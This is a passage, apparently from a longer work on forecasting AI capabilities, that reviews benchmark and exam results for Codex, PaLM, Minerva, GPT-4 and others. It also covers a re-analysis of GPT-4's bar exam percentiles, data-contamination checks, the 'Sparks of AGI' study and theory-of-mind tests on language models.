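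The benchmark score is the average of the scores on each problem. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters, and Codex got it right about once in 200 tries. If exactly one of the 200 programs works, the one-try score for that problem is 0.5%, but the hundred-try score is 50%, because half of all possible selections of 100 programs include the working one.

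Generating a hundred programs therefore helps only a user who can recognise one that works. Chen and colleagues measured this with Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems in one try. With a hundred tries per problem, it solved 77.5% when the team used the tests to find a correct program, and 44.5% when they took the program the model had rated most probable. The 77.5% figure is still useful for forecasting because it showed that Codex could already produce correct programs for many of the problems, so better training or a way to check the output might make it do so more often.

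OpenAI offered code-davinci-002 to outside researchers in 2022 and later counted it among the GPT-3.5 models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists it as solving 47.0% of test problems with one try at each and 92.1% with a hundred.

### Prompting for steps, and PaLM

GPT-3 and Codex improved with more training, but in 2022 researchers at Google found that they could get much better answers without training a model further. Large models were still poor at questions that take several steps of reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the usual few-shot method but wrote out the reasoning in each worked example before giving the answer. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when given ordinary examples, but when the examples show the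 steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

The team tested this on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, with eight such examples. Scores more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models, and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached 56.5% without a calculator. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

The team tested several explanations for the gain other than reasoning. The model might simply benefit from running for longer before it answers, so they had it write a row of dots in place of the steps, and the score stayed at about what it was without the steps. The worked examples might help it recall relevant facts, so they moved the steps to after the answer, and the gain again disappeared. The steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer. The team also read 50 correct answers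 from Google's LaMDA and found sound reasoning behind 48 of them, but they left open whether a network that does this is really reasoning.

A test score used in a catastrophe estimate shows the least a model can do, because someone may later find a better prompt. That prompt can be very simple. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can get a model to write out its reasoning without any worked examples. Tests for dangerous abilities before release have the same limit, since developers cannot try prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

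Google also tested PaLM on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers at many institutions had contributed, often because they expected language models to fail at them. In *PaLM* (2022), Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues reported that the model beat the average person's score over the tasks they compared, though people still did better on 35% of them. One task is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as one in which a soccer player catches a pass in an American football game. Wei and colleagues reported that PaLM scored 95.4% on this task when prompted to write out its reasoning steps, while a sports enthusiast without help scored 84%. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts that they don't mention, PaLM scored 75.6%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier system.

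The joke explanations that impressed Hinton were a much smaller exercise. Chowdhery and colleagues gave PaLM two well-known jokes with explanations they had written, then a new joke to explain. In one of the new jokes, Google hires an eloquent whale for its TPU team because the whale can communicate between two pods. PaLM's explanation was that "pod" can mean a group of whales or a group of TPUs, the chips Google uses to train its models.

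The researchers wrote the test jokes themselves, so PaLM could not have copied the explanations from its training data, although the jokes used the same basic devices as existing ones, such as wordplay. But the paper prints only a handful of explanations and gives no success rate, so readers could conclude that PaLM sometimes explained a new joke very well but could not tell how often.

### Minerva

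In June 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reported that Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on MATH, a benchmark of about 12,000 competition problems for school students. The previous best published score was 6.9%, and Minerva's was far higher than forecasters had expected by then. The problems have no answer options, so a model cannot gain much by guessing.

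Little in Minerva's design was new. The team continued PaLM's training on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics, keeping the formulas that earlier data sets had often stripped out. They gave the model four worked examples with the steps written out, had it attempt each problem 64 times, and took the most common answer. This majority voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct attempts all reach the same one. Unlike Codex's hundred tries, it needs no test to identify the right answer.

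The scores of the intermediate versions show how much each ingredient contributed:

| Model, with steps written out | MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| Minerva, 8 billion parameters | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's davinci-002, open to the public | 19.1% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 33.6% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, with majority voting | 50.3% |

Training on technical text added about 25 points, and voting among sampled answers added about 17. Size alone had done little, since PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored below a Minerva model about one-sixtieth as large. This complicates the lesson of the scaling laws. In June 2022 the fastest way to improve a model's mathematics was to choose its training text well and use more computation on each answer. A forecaster who tracked only model size would have missed this.

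Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva's score of 50.3% came from memorising problems in its training data. They took 100 problems that a mid-sized version had solved with the most agreement between attempts, searched for them in the mathematical web pages used for training, and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and the model did about as well on the new versions as on the old. These checks are good evidence against plain memorisation, although 20 problems is a small sample.

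Minerva's scoring checked only the final answer. When the team read the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers, they judged it faulty in 8% of cases overall and in 30% at the hardest level. Minerva would therefore have been less reliable for proofs than its score suggests.

Minerva also did well on other tests. It scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, compared with a national average of 57% the year before. On 272 undergraduate problems from MIT, in subjects such as special relativity and solid-state chemistry, it scored 30.8% with voting. It added ten-digit numbers correctly more than 80% of the time, whereas two years earlier GPT-3 had got nine in ten five-digit sums wrong. The team still described Minerva's performance as well below that of people.

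### Gato, Flan-PaLM and ChatGPT

All of these models worked with text alone. In May 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind had trained it on 604 tasks, mostly by having it imitate systems built for one task each. Gato is weaker evidence of general ability than that number suggests, because its training had covered nearly everything it could do. GPT-3 was more general in one important respect, because it could attempt a new task from just a few examples in its input.

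In October 2022, Google described Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. It answered 75.2% of questions correctly on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later without any benchmark scores. Paying developers had been using other GPT-3.5 models for months, and published papers had already described preference training. ChatGPT added a free web page where anyone could ask for a poem or a computer program and then ask for changes. Through it, millions of people learned what language models could do, which specialists had already known by the summer.

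### What the public could test, and what it could only read about

Starting in 2020, people outside the big companies could try GPT-3, though at first they had to join a waiting list. Programmers could use models derived from Codex through OpenAI or in GitHub's Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. ChatGPT was open to nearly everybody. Google and DeepMind did not release Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato, Minerva or Flan-PaLM, so outsiders had only the papers and selected examples.

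The difference was large in mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the best OpenAI model available to the public in mid-2022 scored 19.1% on MATH, while their own model, Minerva, scored 50.3%. Part of that gap came from voting among multiple answers, which they did not use for OpenAI's model. With a single attempt at each problem, Minerva scored 33.6%.

At the end of 2022, two well-informed people could have reasonable but different expectations. A researcher who had read the Minerva and Flan-PaLM papers knew that models could pass difficult exams, while a programmer who had spent the year using OpenAI's models knew that they were useful and often wrong. When GPT-4 arrived, the programmer saw Google's and OpenAI's progress at once, and some of what surprised him had already appeared in results that Google published in the summer of 2022.

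The programmer had some excuse, however, because he could not put his own questions to PaLM. A paper whose authors choose the examples is weaker evidence than a model that a sceptic can test. GPT-4 could therefore justify some change of mind even where it did nothing new, because it let the public confirm abilities that Google had only reported.

The table gives the first of these models to show each ability, by date of publication.

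| Date | Ability | Model | Score | Public access by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Adding two-digit numbers from worked examples | GPT-3 | 100% | Yes |
| May 2020 | Short news articles that pass for human work | GPT-3 | Readers identified the author correctly 52% of the time | Yes |
| July 2021 | Writing short Python functions that pass tests | Codex | 28.8% with one try, 70.2% with a hundred | Yes, in later versions |
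| March 2022 | Answering two-thirds of MMLU's exam questions | Chinchilla | 67.6% | No |
| April 2022 | Solving school word problems by prompting alone | PaLM | 56.5% | No |
| April 2022 | Explaining newly written jokes | PaLM | A handful of examples, no score | No |
| May 2022 | Games, image captions, chat and robot control in one network | Gato | 604 training tasks | No |
| June 2022 | Solving half of a set of competition mathematics problems | Minerva | 50.3% on MATH, with voting | No |
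| October 2022 | Answering three-quarters of MMLU's exam questions | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | No |
| November 2022 | Open-ended conversation with the general public | ChatGPT | No score published | Yes |

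## Exam and benchmark scores

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave most prominence to exams that many readers had taken themselves. A bar exam score is easier to understand than Flan-PaLM's 75.2% on MMLU, which few people outside the field could have interpreted. OpenAI's list has 34 entries, from college admission tests to sommelier theory exams. People who cited it mostly argued that advanced AI must be nearer than they had thought.

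### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI took the exam questions from the most recent publicly available official papers and from purchased 2022–2023 practice books. It says it did no training specifically for these exams. In the multiple-choice sections, the prompt included solved questions from a similar exam, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. For nearly every exam, OpenAI adjusted its prompts on one version and then ran a second version once for the published score, so it could not tune the prompts to the scored questions.

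GPT-4 had one attempt at each written question. One or two contractors experienced in marking such work graded the formal essays. OpenAI graded the more technical answers itself, following the official marking guides. Where a written question included a diagram, staff described the diagram in words.

Converting marks to percentiles was simple for some exams. For the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, OpenAI multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130. GPT-4 got 33 of the 40 quantitative questions right, which gave it a score of 163, higher than about 80% of test-takers. The Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for college credit, are marked in whole numbers from 1 to 5. About 15% of pupils get a 5 in biology, so GPT-4's 5 could be anywhere from the 85th to the 100th percentile.

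| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 (about 10th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) | 43 (31st–33rd) |
| GRE, verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
| AP Psychology | 5 of 5 (83rd–100th) | 5 (83rd–100th) |
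| GRE, writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces, programming contests | rating of 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

The lower rows of the table got much less attention than the top one. On exams consisting mainly of essays, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5. On the AMC 10 it answered five of 25 questions correctly, the expected score from guessing among five options. But it got ten right on the AMC 12, the version for older students, so scores on these short tests are noisy and a single result means little.

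The programming results are more reliable. OpenAI simulated each of ten recent Codeforces contests a hundred times, allowing ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations. On LeetCode, a site with practice questions for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems and three of 45 hard ones. GPT-4 therefore did best on exams that test wide reading and was weak on problems that require a long series of new steps.

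### The bar exam: one score, four percentiles

GPT-4 scored 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270. Fast Company's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* traces the claim that GPT-4 passed to a study led by Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor in Chicago, who worked with colleagues at Stanford and at the legal software company Casetext. OpenAI did not run the exam itself.

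The body that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles, and Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, found no source for the "top 10%" figure in OpenAI's technical report. An early draft by Katz's team had only a footnote mentioning a chart from a recent sitting. The closest match Martínez found was a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

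February percentiles make GPT-4's bar exam score look better, because most people who take the exam that month failed it the previous July, and repeat takers score much lower than others. On the latest July chart from Illinois, the same score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile.

July has its own retakers, about 23% of the candidates nationally. To remove them, Martínez estimated how the scores of first-time takers are spread. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and examiners scale the written half to match, so he took the average total to be 287.6. He assumed that the totals follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which left only its width, the standard deviation σ, to find. He got it from the pass rate in New York:

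σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average, and *z* is the pass mark's distance from the average in standard deviations, which is found from the known share of candidates who scored below it. On the resulting curve, 298 is at about the 62nd percentile. That implies a σ of about 34, because 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or 10.4 / 34 = 0.31 standard deviations, and 62% of a normal curve lies below that point.

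Martínez last compared GPT-4 with people who passed. On the same curve, about 30% of first-time takers score below 270. Excluding them leaves 70 of every 100 candidates, and GPT-4 beats 62 − 30 = 32 of those, which puts it at about the 45th percentile. Martínez gives 45th in his results and 48th in his abstract, and 45th is closer to this calculation.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written half (140) |
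|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The bottom right figure is probably too low. Martínez calculated it after excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written section, which is half the usual pass mark of 270. But a candidate who scores 150 on the multiple-choice section and 125 on the written section has 275 and passes. The cutoff therefore excludes many of the successful candidates whom GPT-4 would have beaten on the essays.

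Every row of the table uses the same GPT-4 answers, so which row matters depends on what someone wants to infer. Someone asking whether a machine could soon do a lawyer's work should compare GPT-4 with people who became lawyers. Against that group, it was roughly average overall and weak at writing. Any row can be used to judge how fast the models were improving, as long as it also includes GPT-3.5. Among first-time takers, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at about the 62nd, a rise that Martínez himself called impressive.

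Martínez also checked the score by running the multiple-choice half 50 times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz's team had found. Its score rose from 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question to 79.5% with several solved examples and detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

Martínez could not confirm GPT-4's written score. Katz's team compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland and did not report using an official rubric. The marks those sample answers received are unknown. The graders were lawyers but had no reported training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The team later gave blinded samples to other lawyers, whose marks were as high or higher. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4's writing would drop to the 31st percentile of July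 takers, but its total would be 289 and it would still pass. The claim that GPT-4 passed is therefore much better supported than any claim about what share of test takers it outscored.

### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

To check for contamination, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random 50-character strings from it, and searched the training data for them. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three appeared, then calculated the score without the contaminated questions.

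OpenAI's check for exam questions in GPT-4's training data found a lot of overlap in some exams but very little effect on the scores. On the LSAT, 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions had a match. GPT-4 answered 64% of those correctly and 84% of the rest, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a critical blog post, raises the possibility that the matching questions were harder. OpenAI also searched only for the question or its accompanying text, so a match can mean that GPT-4 was trained on the passage but not the answers. In AP English Literature, 45 of the 55 multiple-choice questions had a match. GPT-4 answered 76% of those correctly and 60% of the remaining questions, of which there were only ten.

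The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, called the method "superficial and sloppy". It detects only exact matches, so a question that appears in the training data with different names and numbers can go undetected. For example, if rewording has left a quarter of a question's 50-character stretches intact, each random pick misses with probability 3/4, and all three miss with probability (3/4)³, or 42%.

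Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence came from Codeforces, because it dates its problems. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from 2021 itself. GPT-4 regularly solved those published before 5 September and failed all of those published after 12 September. It also produced a link to a problem's contest when given only the problem's title, without internet access.

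Ten problems is a small sample, and newer problems might be harder. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) addressed both concerns in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023, along with mathematical puzzles from the site Project Euler, and counted how often each one's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. Among problems from before the cut-off, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty. They found no such link for later problems. Greater difficulty alone would not produce that pattern, but later problems had also had less time to spread on GitHub, which makes a link harder to detect.

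GPT-4 had clearly memorised some programming problems, but this does not show that its published scores were inflated. OpenAI used recent contests for the Codeforces rating, which is one reason the rating was so low. The check found a quarter of HumanEval, the set of Python problems that OpenAI wrote for Codex, in the training data, but GPT-4's score fell only from 67.0% to 65.6% when those problems were excluded.

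Some test questions could not have been in GPT-4's training data. HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, has a secret set of questions, on which GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about ten points above GPT-3.5. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a study by Microsoft and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on medical questions behind a paywall, which it was less likely to have seen. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) used exams for specialist doctors that Poland's medical chamber published on 3 April 2023, after the September 2021 training cut-off of one of the two GPT-4 versions in the study.

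The bar exam is harder to judge. According to Martínez, Katz's team used official multiple-choice questions that the exam's makers had already put on sale, not a fresh exam as Narayanan and Kapoor had supposed. OpenAI searched the training data and found none of these questions, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that nobody outside the company can confirm this. On this evidence, memorisation is a good explanation for GPT-4's success on old programming puzzles but a poor one for its exam results as a whole.

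### Whether an exam measures the same thing in a model

Narayanan and Kapoor thought contamination was a smaller problem than construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Rodney Brooks's objection applies here, because people who pass a bar exam can usually also work out what a client needs, but nobody had shown that the same was true of a language model.

They argue that memorisation is a matter of degree. GPT-4 may never have seen a particular question, but it has read thousands like it, and bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's daily work. It can therefore get by with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. Professional exams add to this problem because they heavily reward subject knowledge, which is the main strength of a model trained on an enormous amount of text. Martínez made the related point that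 GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with access to the book.

Exams often leave out what matters most in practice. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, cites a review of AI in law which found that the abilities with the greatest potential effect are also the hardest to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to stop comparing models with professionals on exams and instead study how professionals work with the tools.

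This objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer or a doctor, but weaker against comparisons between models. GPT-3.5 was also trained on a vast amount of text and could also draw on it when answering, yet it scored 85 points lower on the bar exam. GPT-4 therefore had much more of whatever the exam measures in a language model.

Exam scores could still rise faster than usefulness. OpenAI published one comparison closer to everyday use. People read answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 requests sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's service for programmers, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but in about three cases out of ten they preferred the answer from GPT-3.5, which had failed the bar exam badly.

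How much the objection matters also depends on how AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe. The argument that advanced AI is near because GPT-4 passed professional exams works only if exam scores predict professional performance, and they may not. The objection matters less for misuse, because a model that only recalls facts about chemistry is already useful to a malicious user who wants them, and an exam that rewards recall measures that ability.

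Later models provide a partial test of the sceptical view, because they should have kept failing at new problems if success on exams came mostly from having seen similar questions. GPT-4 had a rating of 392 on Codeforces, and in December 2024 OpenAI claimed a rating of 2727 for its o3 model. *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (raoxj, 2024), a post on the Codeforces forum, questioned how OpenAI had calculated the o3 figure, but no plausible correction would bring it near 392.

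Tests that compare old and new questions have more mixed results. In *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), which uses a weekly series of word puzzles, several models did about as well on puzzles from after December 2024 as on earlier ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.129), though a small study can easily miss a real difference. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cut-off. Every model in the study did better on older International Mathematical Olympiad problems than on newer ones, but in some other competitions the effect was mixed or reversed. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), by a team of Olympiad medallists, used continually updated contest problems to examine the claim that models now beat elite programmers, and found that important limitations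 remained.

Models continued to benefit from memorization, but they also became far better at problems they had not seen. This is evidence against any 2023 prediction that progress would stop at recall. It doesn't show that GPT-4 itself reasoned well, since GPT-4 did poorly on new programming problems.

### How much of it was new

The best results before GPT-4 came from different systems, many of them adapted to a single benchmark. OpenAI published most of the comparison itself. GSM8K is the set of school word problems on which PaLM had scored 56.5%, and DROP tests reading comprehension and requires some arithmetic.

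| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Best earlier score | System that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 75.2% | Flan-PaLM |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 65.8% | GPT-3.5 with CodeT |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 87.3% | Chinchilla, trained further on such problems |
| MATH | No score in OpenAI's report | 50.3% | Minerva, with voting |
| DROP | 80.9 | 88.4 | QDGAT, built for this kind of task |

On MMLU, GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 24.8% for Flan-PaLM, a reduction of nearly half. OpenAI also machine-translated the questions into 26 other languages. In 24 of them, including Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than any earlier language model had in English. GPT-4's training data may have included some of the questions in English, but it's unlikely to have included them in Welsh.

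GPT-4 scored only slightly higher on HumanEval than the best earlier system, GPT-3.5 with CodeT, but it used a simpler method. With CodeT, GPT-3.5 writes many programs and its own tests for each problem, and the tests are used to choose a program, whereas GPT-4 had one try at each problem. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 without CodeT, which scored 48.1%, and came close to the 70.2% that Codex reached with a hundred tries per problem.

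To improve GPT-4's mathematics, OpenAI mixed some of the practice problems published with GSM8K and MATH into the training data. It therefore advised readers to treat the model's 92.0% on GSM8K as something between a test with a few worked examples and a test after special training. The score is more fairly compared with Chinchilla's 87.3% than with the 58.8% that OpenAI listed for Minerva, which had no such training. The technical report gives no result for MATH.

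DROP is the exception in OpenAI's table. QDGAT, a 2020 system designed for questions that combine reading with arithmetic, still scored 7.5 points higher than GPT-4. But QDGAT could not write an essay or a computer program. GPT-4 added breadth, since one model matched or beat most of the specialized systems, usually with only a few examples in its input. Anyone who thought general ability was what AI still lacked had reason to take that breadth seriously, even where individual scores had moved by only a point or two.

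Language models had also taken professional exams before GPT-4. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. The model fell about 17% short of human candidates on average and failed overall, but it did much better than the 25% expected from guessing and reached the average passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. When its first answer was wrong, its second choice was often right. Readers could see from these results that a moderately better model would pass this half of the exam, but they had much less reason to expect it to pass the essays as well.

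About three months before GPT-4's release in March 2023, and within weeks of ChatGPT's, researchers reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the passing mark on questions from the exams that license doctors in the United States. In the same month, Google described Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM adapted to medical questions, and reported that Flan-PaLM itself had correctly answered 67.6% of a set of questions in the style of those exams. GPT-4 scored 75% on a self-assessment programme for practising doctors, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5.

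By 2026 many of the tests in these tables could no longer distinguish between strong models. HumanEval scores had come so close to the maximum that researchers moved on to contest problems, and harder replacements soon stopped being useful too. In February 2026 OpenAI called for retiring SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, after auditing 138 of its problems and finding that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported. In September the research group Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Little more than a year earlier, the best model had solved about 5% of that tier.

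## Exploratory testing: the "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" study

Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft got access to GPT-4 in 2022, while OpenAI was still developing it, and spent several months giving it unusual tasks. They wrote the tasks themselves, rather than using existing exams as OpenAI did in its own report, because they wanted to know whether the model understood anything. In March 2023 they published a 155-page paper arguing that GPT-4 was an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system.

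### Why the team dropped benchmarks

Bubeck explained the choice of exploratory testing over standard tests on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). GPT-4's training data might have included any published test. The BIG-bench files contained a special code to help developers keep the questions out of training data, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Exams for people also don't test abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a website's mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, but it would not have remembered the work the next day, which interviewers don't check. Other tasks, such as writing a film review, have no single right answer to compare with.

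The team made up tasks that it thought nobody had posted online and judged most of the answers by eye. It took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, which lists the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience.

### Five of the demonstrations

Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that mathematicians use to make diagrams from typed commands, so the model had to describe the animal as shapes at particular coordinates. The drawing was crude but had a unicorn's parts, including the horn and tail, and Bubeck took this to mean that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn. The team then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing back into a unicorn, which it did, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human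 reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on them. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes the end of the answer, which places the nail on the bottle cap with its point upwards. That would work because the nail's flat head would stop it from rolling, but GPT-4 attributed this to the sharp tip.

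GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The standard argument multiplies all the primes on any finite list and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of the result's prime factors are on the list. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31, a new prime. GPT-4 had surely read this proof many times, so the hard part was keeping the logic intact while rhyming.

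Bubeck said that GPT-4 would use a search engine to look up facts it lacked if the user told it that one was available. It could also use a tool the user had just invented, given a description of the tool's commands.

In one test, Alice puts a photo in one folder of a shared Dropbox, and Bob moves it to another without telling her. Asked where Alice would look for it, GPT-4 named the first folder. To answer correctly, a person has to distinguish what Alice believes from what is true, which is part of theory of mind, the ability to track other people's mental states. Bubeck said on the podcast that in this respect he couldn't really tell GPT-4 from an adult, and that it had given him thoughtful advice about an argument with his wife.

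### Where GPT-4 failed

Bubeck was just as specific about the failures, and he thought poor planning was among the most serious. His favourite test starts with a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks which single digit to change to reach a different total. If the target is 594, changing the 7 to a 9 works, because it adds 3 × 2 = 6. People find this by trying one digit after another. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and could not revise its choice, because it writes one token after another and cannot go back. The mistake became part of the text it was continuing, which led it to make further mistakes that supported the first.

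GPT-4 made related mistakes in ordinary arithmetic because it often skipped a step, and its accuracy improved when the user asked it to write out every one. It also invented facts. When asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it answered gate C2 instead of B3. A user who taught GPT-4 a new tool one day had to explain the tool again the next. Bubeck said he would call GPT-4 AGI in the full sense if it had memory and could learn.

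GPT-4 was weak at two abilities in the team's borrowed definition of intelligence, planning and learning from experience. Those gaps matter more for a catastrophe estimate than a poor drawing would, because an AI that escaped human control would presumably need both abilities.

### From the demonstrations to "sparks"

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" argues, roughly, that GPT-4 must have learned concepts it can apply in new settings. GPT-4 did well in many fields, and some of its tasks combined skills in ways that nobody was likely to have written down before. According to the paper, a system that could only repeat or lightly edit its training data would have failed at these tasks, and the ability to apply concepts in new settings in almost any subject is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

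Bubeck had some experimental support for the idea that varied training produces general skills. He described two networks, one trained only on systems of equations with three variables and the other on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could not solve systems with four variables, while the second could solve systems with four and five. He thought GPT-4's far more varied data might have forced it to become intelligent to make sense of it, and called this a reasonable hypothesis that researchers might need decades to check.

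It is harder to establish whether the tasks were new. Bubeck was sure that no TikZ unicorn existed online, because he thought nobody would draw one in a mathematical language, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data. This was Marcus's main complaint in Communications of the ACM, where he wrote that scientists could not seriously test the claim of general intelligence. He also relayed a warning from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so a puzzle might not be new to the model for long after someone tried it.

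Outsiders also had no access to the model the team tested, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. An outsider who failed to get a good unicorn drawing in April 2023 could not tell whether the original result was lucky or the public version was worse. Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the study an example of companies using research papers as publicity. He noted that its own introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal.

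Selection is the larger statistical problem. If a model succeeds at one unusual task in five, someone who tries ten such tasks has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one success. A reader shown only that success cannot distinguish this model from one that never fails. Bubeck's team reported many failures as well as successes, but gave no success rate or comparison with people for most of the demonstrations.

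Still, one success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, since random guessing doesn't produce a working program that draws a unicorn. Codex had shown that even occasional success can be useful. But hand-picked examples don't show how often the model would succeed on repeated attempts, or whether it would still succeed if a detail changed. Other researchers tested both, first with false-belief stories.

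### False-belief stories under controlled conditions

This dispute began before GPT-4 came out. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) compared GPT-3 with human participants on stories in which a character either sees or doesn't see someone move an object. Both GPT-3 and the participants were more likely to predict that the character would think the object was in its old place if the character had not seen it moved. The effect was stronger in the participants than GPT-3's predictions could explain.

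*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) then tested a series of models on 40 classic theory-of-mind tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, comparable to children aged three and a half, and a January 2022 version solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist, suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text.

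Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took Kosinski's own stories and changed a detail or two. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on its label and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate. Ullman's changes should have removed that belief, or at least any reason for it:

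| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

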